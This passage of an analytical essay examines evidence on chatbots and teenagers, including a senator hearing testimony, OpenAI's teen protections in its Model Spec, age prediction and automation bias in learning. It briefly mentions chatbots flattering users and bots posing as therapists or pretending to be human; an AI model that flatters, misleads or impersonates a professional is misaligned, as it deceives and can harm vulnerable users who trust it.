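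He began by telling the senators that brain regions that respond to attention and praise mature quickly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, is not fully mature until the mid-twenties. He argued that chatbots that always agree and never tire would therefore appeal especially to teenagers. He cited work from 2002, 2013 and 2016 on the development of the prefrontal cortex, sensitivity to social evaluation, and the effects of "likes" on social media. This work broadly agrees with the slow growth of psychosocial maturity that Icenogle and colleagues measured, but it predates modern chatbots, so applying it to them is an inference.

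The evidence in Prinstein's testimony is thinner on accuracy and trust. He said that chatbots can be factually inaccurate "yet disproportionally powerful for teens", and cited a 2025 preprint about flattery in language models' replies, which is evidence about the models and not about teenagers. He also said that children, adolescents "and even adults" believe that information from AI is more accurate than other information online, citing two papers about how teenagers and German students use AI for their studies. Because this claim includes adults, it does not distinguish adolescents from them.

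One striking claim is that children and adolescents are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers. The two works cited in its footnote don't look like sources for it. One followed adolescents over time to examine social media use and mental health. The other gives recommendations to parents and early-childhood educators, in a collection on learning in the first eight years of life.

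The footnote may be a mistake. Two researchers who worked on the social media study also wrote unpublished work on young people's use of AI, which Prinstein cited elsewhere. He also said that some of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. So the evidence may exist, but the surveys described earlier give the claim only limited support.

Prinstein's testimony was mainly about other risks. He told the senators that chatbots replacing friendships are a greater danger than wrong information, and he described bots that pose as therapists or pretend to be human. Problems with this evidence on trust do not refute those concerns.

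### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

AI companies have rules of their own. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and in December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and other real-world support
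- to treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- to set clear expectations

The announcement's list of subjects that need extra care includes self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, but it does not include wrong answers. None of the four commitments requires the model to help teenagers check what it tells them, although the one on clear expectations might include being open about its limits.

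OpenAI's principles assume that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The company describes its approach as "grounded in developmental science" but names no study in the announcement. It showed a draft to the APA and quotes the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, who recommends that trusted adults supervise and discuss young people's use of AI so that young people learn to review its output critically. His comment comes closer to addressing automation bias than any of OpenAI's commitments, and it makes parents and teachers responsible for doing so.

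OpenAI has also published safety policies that other developers can apply to their own products, and gives the same reason, that teenagers need more protection than adults. The references therefore lead back to the APA, which mostly cites research on social development, along with the weaker evidence on trust.

OpenAI has to know who is under 18 to apply its rules. In December 2025, it was starting to use a model that predicts users' ages. When the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the under-18 version, which adults can leave by verifying their age.

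Such a system will put many adults under the rules for teenagers, even if it is quite accurate. If 10 of every 100 users are under 18, a system that correctly identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of adults would restrict nine teenagers and nine adults. How much this matters depends on what the restrictions do. An adult might resent being unable to discuss a violent novel, but would lose little if the chatbot only asked for a first attempt before it helped with algebra.

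### Protection by age or for everyone

The best argument for protecting young people is that the same mistake can harm them more. A 15-year-old who copies her algebra may never learn it, whereas an accountant who lets software do a sum can already do it by hand. This is true even if teenagers are no more gullible than adults. Young people also have less knowledge to check answers against, and less say in whether they use AI when a school gives it to them.

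There is also a case for acting before the evidence is complete. Prinstein argues that decades of research on adolescent development are enough to identify the risks, and that waiting for long-term studies would repeat the mistakes made with social media. Some safeguards, such as preventing a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it is a licensed therapist, are inexpensive, unlikely to do harm, and justified without a trial.

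It is harder to decide whether to act early on wrong answers, because some remedies that sound sensible, such as labelling bots or encouraging pupils to write their own prompts, have had unwanted effects. The plain chatbot in Turkey already had instructions to act as a tutor, and pupils who used it did worse in the exam. Chinese pupils trusted a bot more when it was labelled as a bot, and French pupils without training made their answers worse when they rewrote good prompts.

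The argument for giving adults the same safeguards is that they do badly without them, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and the mouse game. Adults can also lose skills. Bastani and colleagues mention that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails.

An age limit of 18 is also hard to justify from research on automation bias. The undergraduates whom a chatbot persuaded to abandon correct answers were about 21, which makes them adolescents by Prinstein's definition but adults under OpenAI's rules. A first-year student of 18 and a school pupil of 17 may be learning the same calculus with the same chatbot, with the same risk of copying its answers without understanding them.

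For this problem, a user's situation seems a better guide than their age. Someone learning a skill should have to try a problem before seeing the answer, whether they are 14 or 40, while someone who only needs a train time should just get it. A chatbot could ask which the user wants, or a teacher could choose for a class. Age would still matter in deciding who can turn off the requirement to try first, because a 14-year-old with homework due in the morning has a strong reason to do so and less practice than most adults at putting up with the delay.
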